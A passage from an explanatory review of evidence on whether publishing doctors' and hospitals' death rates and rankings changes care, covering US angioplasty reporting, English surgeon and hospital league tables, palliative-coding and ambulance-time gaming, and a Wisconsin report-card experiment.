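Among patients with major heart attacks, 13.5 percent died in the reporting states and 11.0 percent elsewhere, and the adjusted odds of death were 35 percent higher in the reporting states. Joynt thought the missed angioplasties might have caused the extra deaths, but they are unlikely to explain all of them. The reporting states had about 6 fewer angioplasties and 2.5 more deaths per 100 of these patients, so roughly 40 percent of the people who missed the procedure would have had to die for lack of it to account for the whole difference. Chance or other differences between the states probably contributed, especially since this was one of several subgroups.

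Overall death rates could have been similar even if the missing angioplasties would have helped some patients. Some patients may have had bypass surgery instead, since its use rose as angioplasty fell, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012). The cardiologist Mauro Moscucci suggested in an editorial that better care for those who did have angioplasty might have offset the harm to those who did not. He also suggested possible upcoding, or recording patients as sicker than they were, in the reporting states.

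A later study did find more deaths in reporting states. Waldo and colleagues compared 84,121 heart attack patients in states with and without reporting, and the American College of Cardiology's *Public Reporting and Outcomes in Acute MI* (2015) summarizes their results. In the reporting states, the odds of a procedure to reopen the arteries were 19 percent lower, and 42 percent lower for patients in shock or cardiac arrest. The odds of dying in the hospital were 21 percent higher. Deaths in the hospital are a worse measure than deaths within 30 days, because a hospital that keeps patients longer will record more deaths. This could matter here because, in a separate study of shock patients from 2005 to 2011, the median stay was 12 days in New York and Massachusetts and 9 days in nearby states without reporting.

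### Before and after publication in Massachusetts

States differ in many ways besides whether they publish reports, so Joynt and colleagues also followed Massachusetts over time. Before its reports began, 40.6 percent of its heart attack patients had angioplasty, compared with 41.8 percent in the nonreporting states. Afterwards, the rates were 41.1 percent in Massachusetts and 45.6 percent in the nonreporting states. Among patients in shock or cardiac arrest, the rate went from 44.2 to 43.9 percent in Massachusetts and rose from 36.6 to 44.8 percent in the nonreporting states. Both of Massachusetts's declines relative to the nonreporting states were statistically significant.

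Massachusetts doctors barely reduced their use of angioplasty, while doctors elsewhere increased theirs. Publication may have held Massachusetts doctors back, but their angioplasty rate for the sickest patients had started almost 8 percentage points higher, so the other states may simply have been catching up. In that case, the difference-in-differences estimate would reflect this catch-up rather than an effect of the reports.

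More direct evidence of avoidance comes from hospitals that the Massachusetts reports identified as having too many deaths. After the state named them, the predicted risk of death among their angioplasty patients fell by 18 percent relative to other hospitals, according to *Study: Hospitals May Avoid High-Risk Patients After Identified as Poor Performers* in Becker's Hospital Review. Upcoding would have raised the predicted risk, so these hospitals were probably treating healthier patients. By contrast, the New York hospitals that Cutler and colleagues studied kept their high-risk bypass patients after a bad mark.

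### New York stops counting patients in shock

Cardiologists in New York seemed especially reluctant to treat patients in shock. *Impact of the New York State cardiac surgery and percutaneous coronary intervention reporting system* (Apolito, Greenberg and colleagues, 2008) compared 220 heart attack patients in shock in New York with 325 in other states. The New York patients had about half the odds of receiving angioplasty, although their condition was similar or less severe.

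In 2006 New York's health department began leaving some patients in shock out of the published angioplasty results, at first on a trial basis and then permanently from 2008. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) describes an evaluation of the change that James McCabe and colleagues published that year in JAMA Cardiology. They used the discharge records of 45,977 patients who had a heart attack and shock between 2002 and 2012, of whom 11,298 were in New York. The rest were in Massachusetts, which also published results, and in California, Michigan and New Jersey, which did not.

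After adjustment for differences between patients, those in New York were 28 percent more likely to have angioplasty from 2006 on than before (95 percent confidence interval 19 to 37 percent), while those in the other states were 9 percent more likely (5 to 13). The risk of dying in the hospital fell by 24 percent in New York (19 to 28) and by 9 percent in the other states (6 to 13). All four percentages are relative changes. The hospital's press release, published by Medical Xpress as *Excluding high-risk cardiac patients from public reporting linked to improved outcomes* (2016), gives the same ones. Without adjustment, the share of New York patients who had angioplasty rose from 30.5 to 39.7 percent and the share who died fell from 47.1 to 35.5 percent, according to Zimmet's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*.

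The extra angioplasties can't explain all of the fall in deaths. If New York had changed only as much as the other states, about 33 percent of its shock patients would have had angioplasty instead of 39, and about 43 percent would have died instead of 36. If the exclusion caused the whole difference, it led to about 6 more procedures and 7 fewer deaths per 100 patients, so each procedure would have saved more than one life. At the trial's rate of 13 lives per 100 patients, 6 procedures would save about one. Doctors may have become more willing to use other treatments too, but some of the fall must have another cause.

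*Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) casts more doubt on the size of the effect. It compares the shares of patients who had angioplasty among 1,063 shock patients in New York and 1,063 matched patients in Michigan.

| | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |
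| Difference in percentage points | 10.1 | 12.8 | 17.1 |

Use of angioplasty for shock patients rose in New York when the exclusion began, but it rose more in Michigan, which had no such policy change, so the gap between the states widened. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results. McCabe's study deserves more weight because it was about 20 times as large, and chance could account for much of the widening in the smaller study. Still, the two studies disagree about whether New York narrowed the gap at all, though both found that its shock patients remained less likely to have angioplasty than those elsewhere. If the gap was due to doctors avoiding these patients, the exclusion may have reduced the avoidance but did not end it.

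A second exclusion seems to have had no effect. In 2010 New York stopped counting some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, examined 26,379 heart attack patients with cardiac arrest in New York and several other states. The New York patients were 21 percent less likely than the others to have angioplasty before the change and 18 percent less likely after it. The changes in angioplasty and deaths in New York did not differ significantly from those in the other states. Perhaps too few patients qualified for the exclusion, or publication had never caused the lower rate.

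*Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) describes a survey, published in 2018, of cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts. Almost two-thirds of those who responded said they had avoided angioplasty at least twice for fear that a bad outcome would hurt their published results. The survey cannot show how many patients they turned away or whether those patients would have benefited.

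*Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Adi, Ramsis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed patients with major heart attacks and shock at 11 New York hospitals between 2016 and 2022. Doctors used invasive methods to examine or treat the heart in 87 percent of them. For the rest, the reasons doctors most often recorded were uncertainty about brain damage, the wishes of the patient or family, and other illnesses. The authors think risk aversion still plays a role. They may be right, since few doctors would write in a chart that they had avoided a procedure to protect their figures. But the recorded reasons are also good medical ones, and the study did not compare New York with another state.

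### Who counts as being in shock

New York excludes patients only if their shock is "refractory", meaning that it persists despite treatment. This limit makes the exclusion harder to abuse but also less reassuring to doctors. Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues (2019) point out in *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* that someone may decide after the procedure that the shock was not refractory, and a death would then count against the doctor.

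Doctors also have a reason to describe more patients as in refractory shock. They can show that a patient qualifies by measuring pressures inside the heart with a catheter. Bangalore's team found that shock patients in New York became significantly more likely to have this test after the exclusion, although its use in heart attack patients overall had declined. This suggests that doctors were trying to meet the criteria, but it does not show that they labeled patients falsely, because the test may have confirmed real shock.

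Broader labeling could also help explain why deaths fell so much in McCabe's study. Suppose 47 of 100 shock patients die, and hospitals then start recording 20 milder patients as being in shock, of whom 2 die. The death rate drops from 47 to 41 percent without any change in care. Adjusting for patients' other illnesses would remove only part of this effect. Comparing shock diagnoses per 100 heart attacks in New York and elsewhere would be a simple test for it.

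Excluding these patients makes little difference to most published ratings. Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017) reports that researchers recalculated New York's death rates with all shock patients included and with all of them excluded. The results correlated closely with the official ones, at 0.99 for doctors and 0.92 for hospitals. But 10 to 15 percent of the doctors rated unusually good or bad under one of the exclusion rules were not under the other, so the publisher's choice of rule could affect their careers. In an accompanying editorial, Frederic Resnic and Arjun Majithia proposed that the state keep reviewing every case but leave all patients who were in shock before angioplasty out of the public reports.

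### Machines that support the heart

If doctors avoid risky procedures in general, they may also be less likely to use mechanical support, meaning pumps and other machines that keep blood flowing while the heart is failing. Singh and colleagues studied 13,043 hospital stays for cardiogenic shock between 2005 and 2011, comparing New York and Massachusetts, which published results, with five nearby states that did not. After matching similar patients, they found that 32.2 percent received this support in the reporting states, compared with 36.4 percent in the others.

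The study's main result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.50, makes the gap look much larger than the matched percentages alone, which give a ratio of about 0.83. The gap was also wider among patients who had not had a heart attack. Few of them would have needed angioplasty, so fear of the angioplasty reports is unlikely to explain why support was withheld from them. Among patients who had both a heart attack and shock, support was less common in the reporting states but deaths in the hospital were not. The study is weak evidence that publication changed the use of these machines, and even weaker evidence that it caused deaths.

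### Named cardiologists in Britain

Britain began publishing the results of individual angioplasty doctors in 2012, several years after it first did so for heart surgeons. *The association between the public reporting of individual operator outcomes with patient profiles* (Jones, Rathod and colleagues, 2019) covers 123,780 procedures in London between 2005 and 2015. In an interrupted time series, which compares results after a change with a projection of the earlier trend, deaths within 30 days were about 35 percent lower than projected. Major complications in the hospital fell from 2.7 to 2.3 percent of procedures.

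Over the same period, the patients became older and sicker, and more of them were in shock or had suffered a cardiac arrest. If doctors had been avoiding high-risk patients, the opposite should have happened. Upcoding could make patients look sicker, but not older. Kelham and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the London study, suggest that doctors in the National Health Service may feel less pressure from published results because their patients have less choice, though they concede that emergency patients can seldom choose a doctor anywhere.

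However, the London registry contains only people who had angioplasty, so it cannot show how other patients fared, which is the gap that Joynt and colleagues had set out to fill. Doctors could have treated more shock patients than before and still turned away some whom they would otherwise have accepted. The London study also had no comparison region. Deaths had been rising before publication as doctors took on riskier patients, and the 35 percent estimate depends on the assumption that this rise would have continued. The London results are still good evidence that doctors did not turn away risky patients on a large scale.

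## Named surgeons and hospital league tables in England

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, an unusually high number of children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. In 2001 a public inquiry recommended that patients be able to compare results between hospital trusts, which run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, and between the consultants' units within them. That year Dr Foster, a company that analyzes health data, published death rates after bypass surgery for named hospitals throughout the UK.

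Publishing surgeons' results took longer. The heart surgeons' professional society listed every consultant in a 2003 report but withheld their exact death rates, according to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*. The society reported only whether each surgeon met its standard, a death rate within the 99.99 percent confidence interval around the national average. An average surgeon would fail that test by chance about once in 10,000, so only extreme results could be flagged. In March 2005 the Guardian used the new Freedom of Information Act to obtain and publish surgeons' death rates, some of them not adjusted for how ill the patients were. That month Bridgewater (2005) also published the results of 25 surgeons in north-west England, on the surgeons' behalf.

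### Heart surgery in the north-west

Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues (2007), in *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes*, looked for improvement and patient selection in the same region. They studied 25,730 patients who had bypass surgery at its four NHS heart centers between April 1997 and March 2005, and compared the four years before April 2001 with the four years after. They predicted each patient's risk of death with EuroSCORE, which adds up points for age, kidney disease and other risk factors.

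| | 1997–98 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in the hospital | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Predicted deaths | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Actual deaths divided by predicted deaths | 0.80 | 0.51 |

If predicted deaths had stayed at 3.0 percent, the ratio would still have fallen to 0.60. So about 70 percent of the improvement came from fewer deaths and the rest from higher predicted risk. Green and Wintfeld estimated that changes in recording could account for about 40 percent of the improvement in New York. At least some of the extra risk in England was real, because patients' median age rose from 63 to 65.

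The region's surgeons also did not turn to healthier patients overall. They operated on an average of 449 high-risk patients a year before April 2001 and 547 a year afterwards, and this group's share of all patients rose from 14.1 to 16.8 percent. The number at very high risk did not change significantly, going from 41 to 47 a year. However, previous bypass surgery and a severely weakened heart became less common among the patients. Surgeons may have been avoiding people with these risk factors, but cardiologists were also treating more people with angioplasty instead of surgery during these years.

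It is much less clear that publication caused the fall in deaths. The study had no comparison group, and the region had been giving its surgeons private feedback on their results since 1997. Bridgewater and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of publication from that of collecting and using the data. The Guardian printed surgeons' results only in the last month of the eight years studied, so this is not really a study of naming surgeons. Surgeons had known for some time that their results would be published, which is why Bridgewater and colleagues chose 2001 as the dividing line.

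Like the London angioplasty registry, the database left out patients whom doctors refused to treat. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* covers some of them. Of 382 patients referred for planned heart surgery to six surgeons at Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester in one year, 49 did not have an operation. The surgeons considered 68 percent of the 49, or about 9 percent of everyone referred, too risky to operate on. Many of these refusals were probably right, and one year of data is not enough to tell whether publication made them more common.

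### What surgeons said about each other

Surgeons' own accounts are more worrying than the patient data. Bridgewater and colleagues describe a survey in 2000 by the BBC program Newsnight, in which 80 percent of British heart surgeons favored publication, but 90 percent thought that they or their colleagues were already avoiding high-risk cases in anticipation of it. Only 6 percent thought the available risk adjustment was accurate.

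Fewer surgeons admit to avoiding high-risk operations themselves. In a survey by Samer Nashef, a heart surgeon at Papworth Hospital near Cambridge, 30% of 115 specialists said they had recommended treatment without surgery to high-risk patients to avoid a poor mortality rating (Knapton, *One in Three Heart Surgeons Refuse Difficult Operations*, 2016). The Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery (SCTS) objected in its *Statement on survey of Cardiothoracic surgeons* (2016) that the group was small and self-selecting, but accepted that publishing surgeons' results could make them too cautious.

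The survey and the patient data do not necessarily conflict. If 30 percent of the 30 surgeons in Bridgewater's study had each steered one high-risk patient a year away from surgery, nine patients a year would have been missing from nearly 600 at high or very high risk. The study could not have detected that, because the number of such patients was rising by more than nine a year for other reasons. The study is good evidence against large-scale avoidance, but some patients may still have missed an operation that would have helped them.

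### Bowel cancer surgeons after 2013

In June 2013, England extended the practice to nine other kinds of treatment and surgery, including bowel surgery. The published figure for bowel surgery was each surgeon's adjusted death rate within 90 days of planned major surgery to remove bowel cancer. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 111,431 people diagnosed with the disease between April 2011 and March 2015. The records came from a national audit to which NHS hospitals must submit details of every new case, so the study could follow patients whom surgeons turned down as well as those who had surgery.

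| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Major operations that were planned | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| Predicted deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Deaths within 90 days of urgent or emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| Deaths within six months of diagnosis, without major surgery | 32.6% | 32.1% |

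If surgeons had refused more patients, the share who had major surgery should have fallen. The study included enough patients to make a fall of more than about 0.7 of a percentage point unlikely. A fall of that size would mean around 325 fewer patients having major surgery, so the study cannot rule out a small increase in refusals. But the patients who had planned surgery had the same predicted risk as before, and those who did not have major surgery were no more likely to die.

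The share of surgical patients whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body fell from 9.6 to 7.2 percent. This would be expected if surgeons were avoiding high-risk patients, but surgeons in the United States and elsewhere in Europe were also operating on fewer patients whose cancer had spread. In 2013, the audit also changed how it recorded the spread of cancer, and its records became less complete.

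Vallance and colleagues looked for two kinds of gaming. Surgeons could remove a patient from the published results by calling a planned operation urgent, but the share of urgent and emergency operations hardly changed. They could also raise their expected number of deaths by giving patients a worse ASA grade, a doctor's rating of how fit a patient is before surgery, but these grades did not change significantly. Both kinds of gaming would have been difficult, because audit staff rather than surgeons entered the data, and the bowel surgeons' association recommended that the anesthetist set the grade before the surgeon removed the cancer. The data on deaths came from national death records.

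Deaths after planned surgery were already falling, but after June 2013 they fell faster than the earlier trend predicted. The change was statistically significant whether the researchers modeled it as a sudden drop, a steeper decline or both. Deaths after urgent and emergency surgery, which the published results did not include, did not fall. This is some of the best evidence that naming individuals can make care safer, because neither selection nor recording seems to explain the faster decline.

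Still, something else that helped only planned patients could have produced the same pattern. Hospitals were adopting programs to prepare patients for surgery and speed their recovery, and they can do little of this before an emergency operation. Vallance and colleagues think publication may have encouraged such measures by making surgeons feel more responsible and involving the rest of the team. With no comparison country and less than two years of results after publication, the study cannot show whether hospitals would have adopted them anyway. The audit had named hospitals since 2010, so the study estimates only the added effect of naming surgeons.

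Vallance and colleagues cite another survey, in which almost all of the 293 English bowel surgeons who responded were concerned that colleagues might avoid high-risk patients. As in heart surgery, this fear was far more widespread than any avoidance found in the patient data. Trainees noticed that they got fewer chances to operate on patients whose results would count.

### Heart surgeons' names disappear again

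By January 2015, 58 percent of the British heart and chest surgeons who answered a questionnaire opposed publishing individual death rates, though a large majority supported publishing team results. Their society, SCTS, states in *Unit and Outcome Data* that it no longer publishes named surgeons' results and that public data will cover only whole units, although Leivaditis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the UK still publishes named results through the society. SCTS also wants to present the unit data in ways that make league tables difficult to compile.

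While surgeons' individual results still counted, the society had devised a way to protect high-risk patients. Two consultants could operate together, and the result would count for the unit, not for either surgeon. To prevent abuse, the unit had to decide this before the day of surgery and record the decision at a meeting, and both surgeons had to stay for the whole operation. The society warned that units' patient risk scores, and eventually their raw death rates, might rise. It evidently believed that some patients who needed surgery were not getting it.

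The definition of an emergency was also a problem, because emergencies did not count toward a surgeon's published results. The society asked what should happen if one surgeon refused to operate on a patient who had been in the hospital for days, and a colleague agreed to operate the next day. It polled its members on ten hypothetical cases and then proposed tighter definitions. An emergency would be an operation within 24 hours of admission for a life-threatening condition, or one that a patient already in the hospital needed within 24 hours because they had gotten worse.

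NHS surgeons can still compare their own results with local and national averages, and medical directors can see the results of every surgeon in their trust. GIRFT's *National Consultant Information Programme (NCIP)* describes the NHS database they use, which covers more than 500 procedures in 13 surgical specialties. The data are not for publication, according to a document from BAUS, the urological surgeons' association.

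### Palliative care codes and hospital death ratios

Surgeons' death rates cover one kind of operation, but the hospital standardized mortality ratio, developed by Brian Jarman of Imperial College London, covers most of a hospital's patients. Dr Foster published it in an annual guide. Like New York's adjusted death rate, the ratio compares observed with expected deaths, but it sets the national average at 100. The model adjusted for whether the hospital had recorded a patient as receiving palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than cure. Without some adjustment of this kind, a hospital would look more dangerous simply because it cared for more dying patients.

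Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deaths and 1,000 expected deaths, and 150 of the patients who died had an average predicted risk of 20 percent. If adding the palliative code to their records raises that average to 60 percent, expected deaths rise by 150 × 0.4 = 60. The ratio falls from 100 to 94, though the number of deaths is the same.

In March 2007, new guidance allowed hospitals to use the palliative care code for patients who had no effective treatment and were supported by a palliative care team, even if they were not terminally ill. Nationally, hospitals coded 3.3 percent of deaths as palliative in 2006–07 and 16.4 percent in 2012–13, according to The Comet's *Lister Hospital Trust refutes claims of trying to ‘hide poor care’*. Lister's trust, which denied hiding poor care, had the highest share in the country at 43.5 percent, up from about 10 percent in 2008.

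The most notorious case was Mid Staffordshire, a trust that the regulator was investigating for poor care. *Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) reports that Dr Foster's 2009 guide rated the trust the ninth safest in England and one of the five most improved, while the regulator called it "appalling". *The coding maze*, by Straight Statistics, adds that the trust's mortality ratio for broken hips was 19.87, so these patients appeared to be dying at a fifth of the expected rate. When asked about the figure, the trust credited "substantially improved coding procedures".

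Part of the explanation was that the trust had changed which illness it recorded as the main diagnosis. When a patient with a broken hip developed pneumonia and stayed in the hospital because of it, the coders could record pneumonia as the main diagnosis. Between 2007–08 and 2008–09, cases with a broken hip as the main diagnosis fell by 70 percent, and the trust's death ratio for broken hips fell from 259 to 93.

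Jarman told a public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire that the trust and two others nearby had made a "concerted effort" to remove deaths from their records, according to a 2011 report in HSJ, a health management magazine. Their use of the palliative code rose sharply in 2008, a year after the new guidance and just as the regulator began its investigation. By the third quarter, the code appeared on the records of about 30 percent of patients who died at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40 percent at George Eliot Hospital and 78 percent at Walsall. Jarman said the increase could be real only if the three had become "terminal care hospitals overnight".

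Walsall said it had overused the palliative care code by mistake. A review of its records had found that it was using the code too little, so it told its coders to correct this, but they misread the instruction and used the code for patients who should not have had it. The trust's mortality ratio fell by more than 30 percent in three years. Its medical director told Straight Statistics that palliative coding accounted for about a third of the improvement, and he credited the rest to other changes, including further improvements in coding.

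The inquiry found no evidence that the three trusts had conspired, and thought it unlikely that staff at Mid Staffordshire had dishonestly planned to manipulate the data. The new coding manager there wanted to correct poor records and had begun coding every death herself. But the inquiry could not rule out gaming. It concluded that hospitals should treat a bad ratio as a serious reason to examine their care, but should take little reassurance from a good one unless someone independent has checked it.

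Even at Mid Staffordshire, coding accounted for only part of the improvement. In Jarman's figures, the trust's expected deaths rose by 50 between 2007 and 2009, while its observed deaths fell by 130. Some of that fall may also reflect a change in recording, because the trust had stopped counting people who were dead on arrival as admitted patients. Jarman argued that palliative coding made little difference to most hospitals' relative positions, and that analysts could detect sudden changes in its use. That may be right for the average hospital, but the few that changed their coding most included some that Dr Foster had presented as examples of improvement.

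A high ratio did sometimes lead inspectors to hospitals with poor care. Jarman points out that the Mid Staffordshire trust and the Basildon and Thurrock trust both had high ratios while the regulator, relying largely on what trusts said about themselves, rated them well. Inspectors who visited found poor standards at both. Basildon had the worst ratio in England in the 2009 guide, and according to Straight Statistics it responded by recruiting more coders rather than doctors.

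Since October 2011 the NHS has published its own measure, the summary hospital-level mortality indicator (SHMI). NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) explains that the SHMI does not adjust for palliative care because trusts differ so much in how they record it. Alongside the indicator, the NHS publishes the share of each trust's deaths with a palliative care code. Trusts therefore can't improve their SHMI by using the code, but a hospital in an area without a hospice may now look worse than it is unless readers make the allowance themselves.

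Other records still affect the indicator. Over five and a half years it fell by 24 percent nationally, but by only 18 percent when analysts left patients' additional illnesses out of the model. Roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from fuller recording of those illnesses. NHS Digital also warns that the indicator may rise at trusts that have moved patients treated and sent home the same day to a different dataset. These patients seldom die, so removing them leaves a sicker group.

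### Star ratings, 2001 to 2005

A bad result had more serious consequences in the government's own rankings. From 2001 to July 2005, the government gave every NHS trust in England between zero and three stars each year. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this policy naming and shaming. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets and gave the most weight to a small set of key ones, many of them about waiting times. Chief executives of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs, and trusts with three stars gained more independence.

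One target, set in 1996, was for ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and many services had missed it for years. Performance jumped when the target began to count toward star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service was reaching nearly 70 percent in time, according to Bevan and Hood's longer paper.

Some ambulance services recorded false response times. If a service records times honestly, the number of calls should fall gradually as the minutes increase. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop just after it, which suggests that staff had rewritten times of between eight and nine minutes. Inspectors found such "corrections" at about a third of ambulance services. A service that reached 71 percent of calls within eight minutes and another 5 percent in the next minute could meet the target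 by rewriting the later times, without responding any faster.

Ambulance services could also change which calls counted. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening varied from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, too much for differences in patients to explain. Some services started timing their response when the phone rang, and others only once they had details of the call.

The government wanted emergency departments to treat and then admit or discharge patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. But some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time, and some brought in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring performance. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients had spent less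 than four hours in the department, but in an independent survey only 77 percent of patients said so. Imprecise memories are unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap.

In 2002, auditors checked waiting lists for planned treatment at 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting at three. The worst harm came from an eye hospital in Bristol that met its target for new patients by delaying and canceling follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. An audit of the hospital's waiting times would not have detected the problem.

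### England and Wales compared

Wales had the same kind of health service and also set targets for waiting times, but it did not rank its hospitals by name. By 2002 waits for hospital treatment had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to an impact case study from the London School of Economics, where Gwyn Bevan is a professor. England was also the only one of the four UK countries to meet the eight-minute ambulance target. The other three missed it by so much that their ambulance services would have publicly failed under the English system. England spent less on health per person than any of them.

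The comparison suggests that much of the English improvement was real. Inspectors found rewritten ambulance times at only a minority of services, too few to explain the improvement. Three of 41 trusts had deliberately false waiting lists, which cannot account for a national decline in waiting. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because nobody audited the figures systematically and the totals included both false and genuine times.

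It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from publication. English managers faced tougher targets than Welsh ones, and the threat to their jobs might have led to improvement without any public rating. Bevan attributes the difference mainly to the damage a bad rating did to a trust's reputation. He led the work on star ratings at the commission that inspected the NHS, so he knows the system firsthand but is not a neutral judge of it.

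### The league tables of 2025

In September 2025 England went back to ranking trusts. NHS England, which runs the health service, now publishes separate quarterly tables for hospital trusts, ambulance trusts, and mental health and community trusts. Each trust gets a score based on measures such as waits for planned and emergency treatment, cancer care, patient safety, staff surveys and finances, and the score places it in one of four groups. Trusts near the top get more freedom, and those near the bottom get more intervention.

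A trust's position in the table depends on more than its safety. A trust that runs a deficit can be placed no higher than the third group, however well it treats its patients. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London came top of the first hospital table, but it treats only eye diseases, so it is a poor comparison for a general hospital with a busy emergency department.

There is little evidence so far on how the tables have changed what trusts do. Every English trust entered them at the same time, so researchers will again need to use Wales or Scotland as a comparison. Several of the measures, including the four-hour target for emergency departments, closely resemble the old star rating targets, and trusts could still meet them in the old ways. A new survey asking patients how long they waited would be a cheap way to find out whether trusts are doing this.

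## Public reports compared with private feedback in Wisconsin

Publishing a hospital's results also tells its staff how the hospital is doing, and that feedback alone might lead them to improve. In north-west England, Bridgewater and colleagues could not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of publicity. An experiment in Wisconsin came closer to separating them.

In the fall of 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison that buys health care together, published a report card called QualityCounts on 24 hospitals. It rated each hospital's deaths and complications as better than, the same as or worse than expected, overall and in hip and knee surgery, heart care and childbirth. Eight hospitals did worse than expected in childbirth. The Alliance listed the best hospitals first and highlighted them with a band of color. The report came with the Madison newspaper, and some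 employers sent it to workers' homes.

### Three groups of hospitals

Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared the hospitals that had a public report with Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals. They randomly assigned each of the 98 to receive either a private report on its own performance or no report. They dropped seven hospitals with inadequate data, which left 115. Their table of hospital characteristics covers only 111, of which 24 had a public report, 41 had a private one and 46 had none.

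The 24 hospitals in the public group were chosen because they served the Alliance's area, not at random. They had dealt with the Alliance before, which may have made them more responsive to its criticism. The three groups did not differ significantly in size or performance at the start, but in groups this small, even substantial differences may not be statistically significant. Only 5 percent of the public group had a better-than-expected rating in childbirth, compared with 21 percent of the private group and 26 percent of the group with no report, so it may have had more room to improve.

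The private reports also contained less information about how other hospitals had performed. A hospital that learns it is doing worse than others might try harder even if nobody else knows, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of publicity.

### What the hospitals did

About nine months after publication, the researchers asked managers at all the hospitals what they were doing to improve care. In *Hospital Performance Reports*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) then compared the hospitals' original childbirth ratings with their ratings two years after publication. The table combines results from the two studies.

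| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in childbirth, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor childbirth ratings that were working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor childbirth ratings that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

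All three groups of hospitals had put most of their effort into the same areas, such as pain control and preventing falls. Publication therefore seems to have added work on the published problems without changing the hospitals' main priorities. The hospitals reported their own activity, and managers whose hospital had just received a bad public rating had a reason to say they were doing something about it. There was also no survey before publication to show what the hospitals were already doing.

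The later ratings are better evidence. Five of the 12 poorly rated hospitals that received no report also improved, so following only the publicly rated hospitals would have been misleading. But the ratings came from hospital discharge records, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in recording. When the researchers asked the publicly rated hospitals how their scores would improve, 15 percent said only through changes in coding, while 62 percent mentioned efforts to improve care.

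In a second analysis, which accounted for hospitals' size and the variability of their scores, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount, and both improved significantly more than the group with no report. The public group did no better than the private one mainly because of one large regional hospital whose childbirth rating got worse. Without that hospital, the average improvement in score was 0.69 in the public group, 0.37 in the private group and 0.10 in the group with no report, and all the differences were significant.

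Hibbard and colleagues treat the large hospital as an exception, but the Alliance named it and it got worse, so a conclusion that depends on leaving it out is fragile. The evidence for publicity over private feedback comes mostly from the eight poorly rated hospitals and from what managers said they were doing.

### Reputation or lost patients

Hibbard and colleagues concluded that hospitals acted to protect their reputations rather than to avoid losing patients. Managers of publicly rated hospitals tended to expect the report to hurt their hospital's image if its scores were poor and to help it if they were good. They did not expect the report to affect their market share.

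They were apparently right about market share. The researchers examined 2,234 hospital stays by people insured through the Alliance's employers, in the year before publication and the year after, and found no shift toward better hospitals. The sample had fewer than 50 stays per hospital per year, so they could have missed a small shift. Changing hospitals was also unusually difficult in this area, because more than 85 percent of doctors had arrangements that tied them to a single hospital. Still, Jha and Epstein found no lasting link between performance and market share in New York either.

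The report affected what people thought of the hospitals, though in most cases not for long. Before publication, 40 percent of the people surveyed could correctly name a poorly rated hospital. Soon afterwards, 63 percent of those who had seen or heard of the report could do so, but two years later the figure was 46 percent. By then only 14 percent of residents surveyed had come across the report, and a tenth of these, or between 1 and 2 percent of all residents surveyed, had used it to choose or recommend a hospital. But almost half of those who knew of the report had talked about it with someone, which could worry a hospital even if no patients left.

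The managers' opinion of the data also supports the reputation explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers at publicly rated hospitals rated the data's validity 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 in the private group, and managers of the worst-rated hospitals were the most skeptical. Managers who doubted the ratings but still worked to improve them were probably worried about who else would see them.

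However, a good reputation can bring a hospital money. Hospitals in the area raised an average of $250,000 a year from donors, and the Alliance paid for the care of about 7.5 percent of the region's privately insured people. Some hospitals may have been trying to satisfy the Alliance, a large customer, rather than the public.

In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin use the Wisconsin experiment to test whether feedback alone strongly motivates hospitals. They argue that if it did, hospitals with private reports should have responded as much as those with public ones. The hospitals with private reports started fewer projects, but their results improved just as much in the analysis that included every hospital.

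### Private reports first in Ontario

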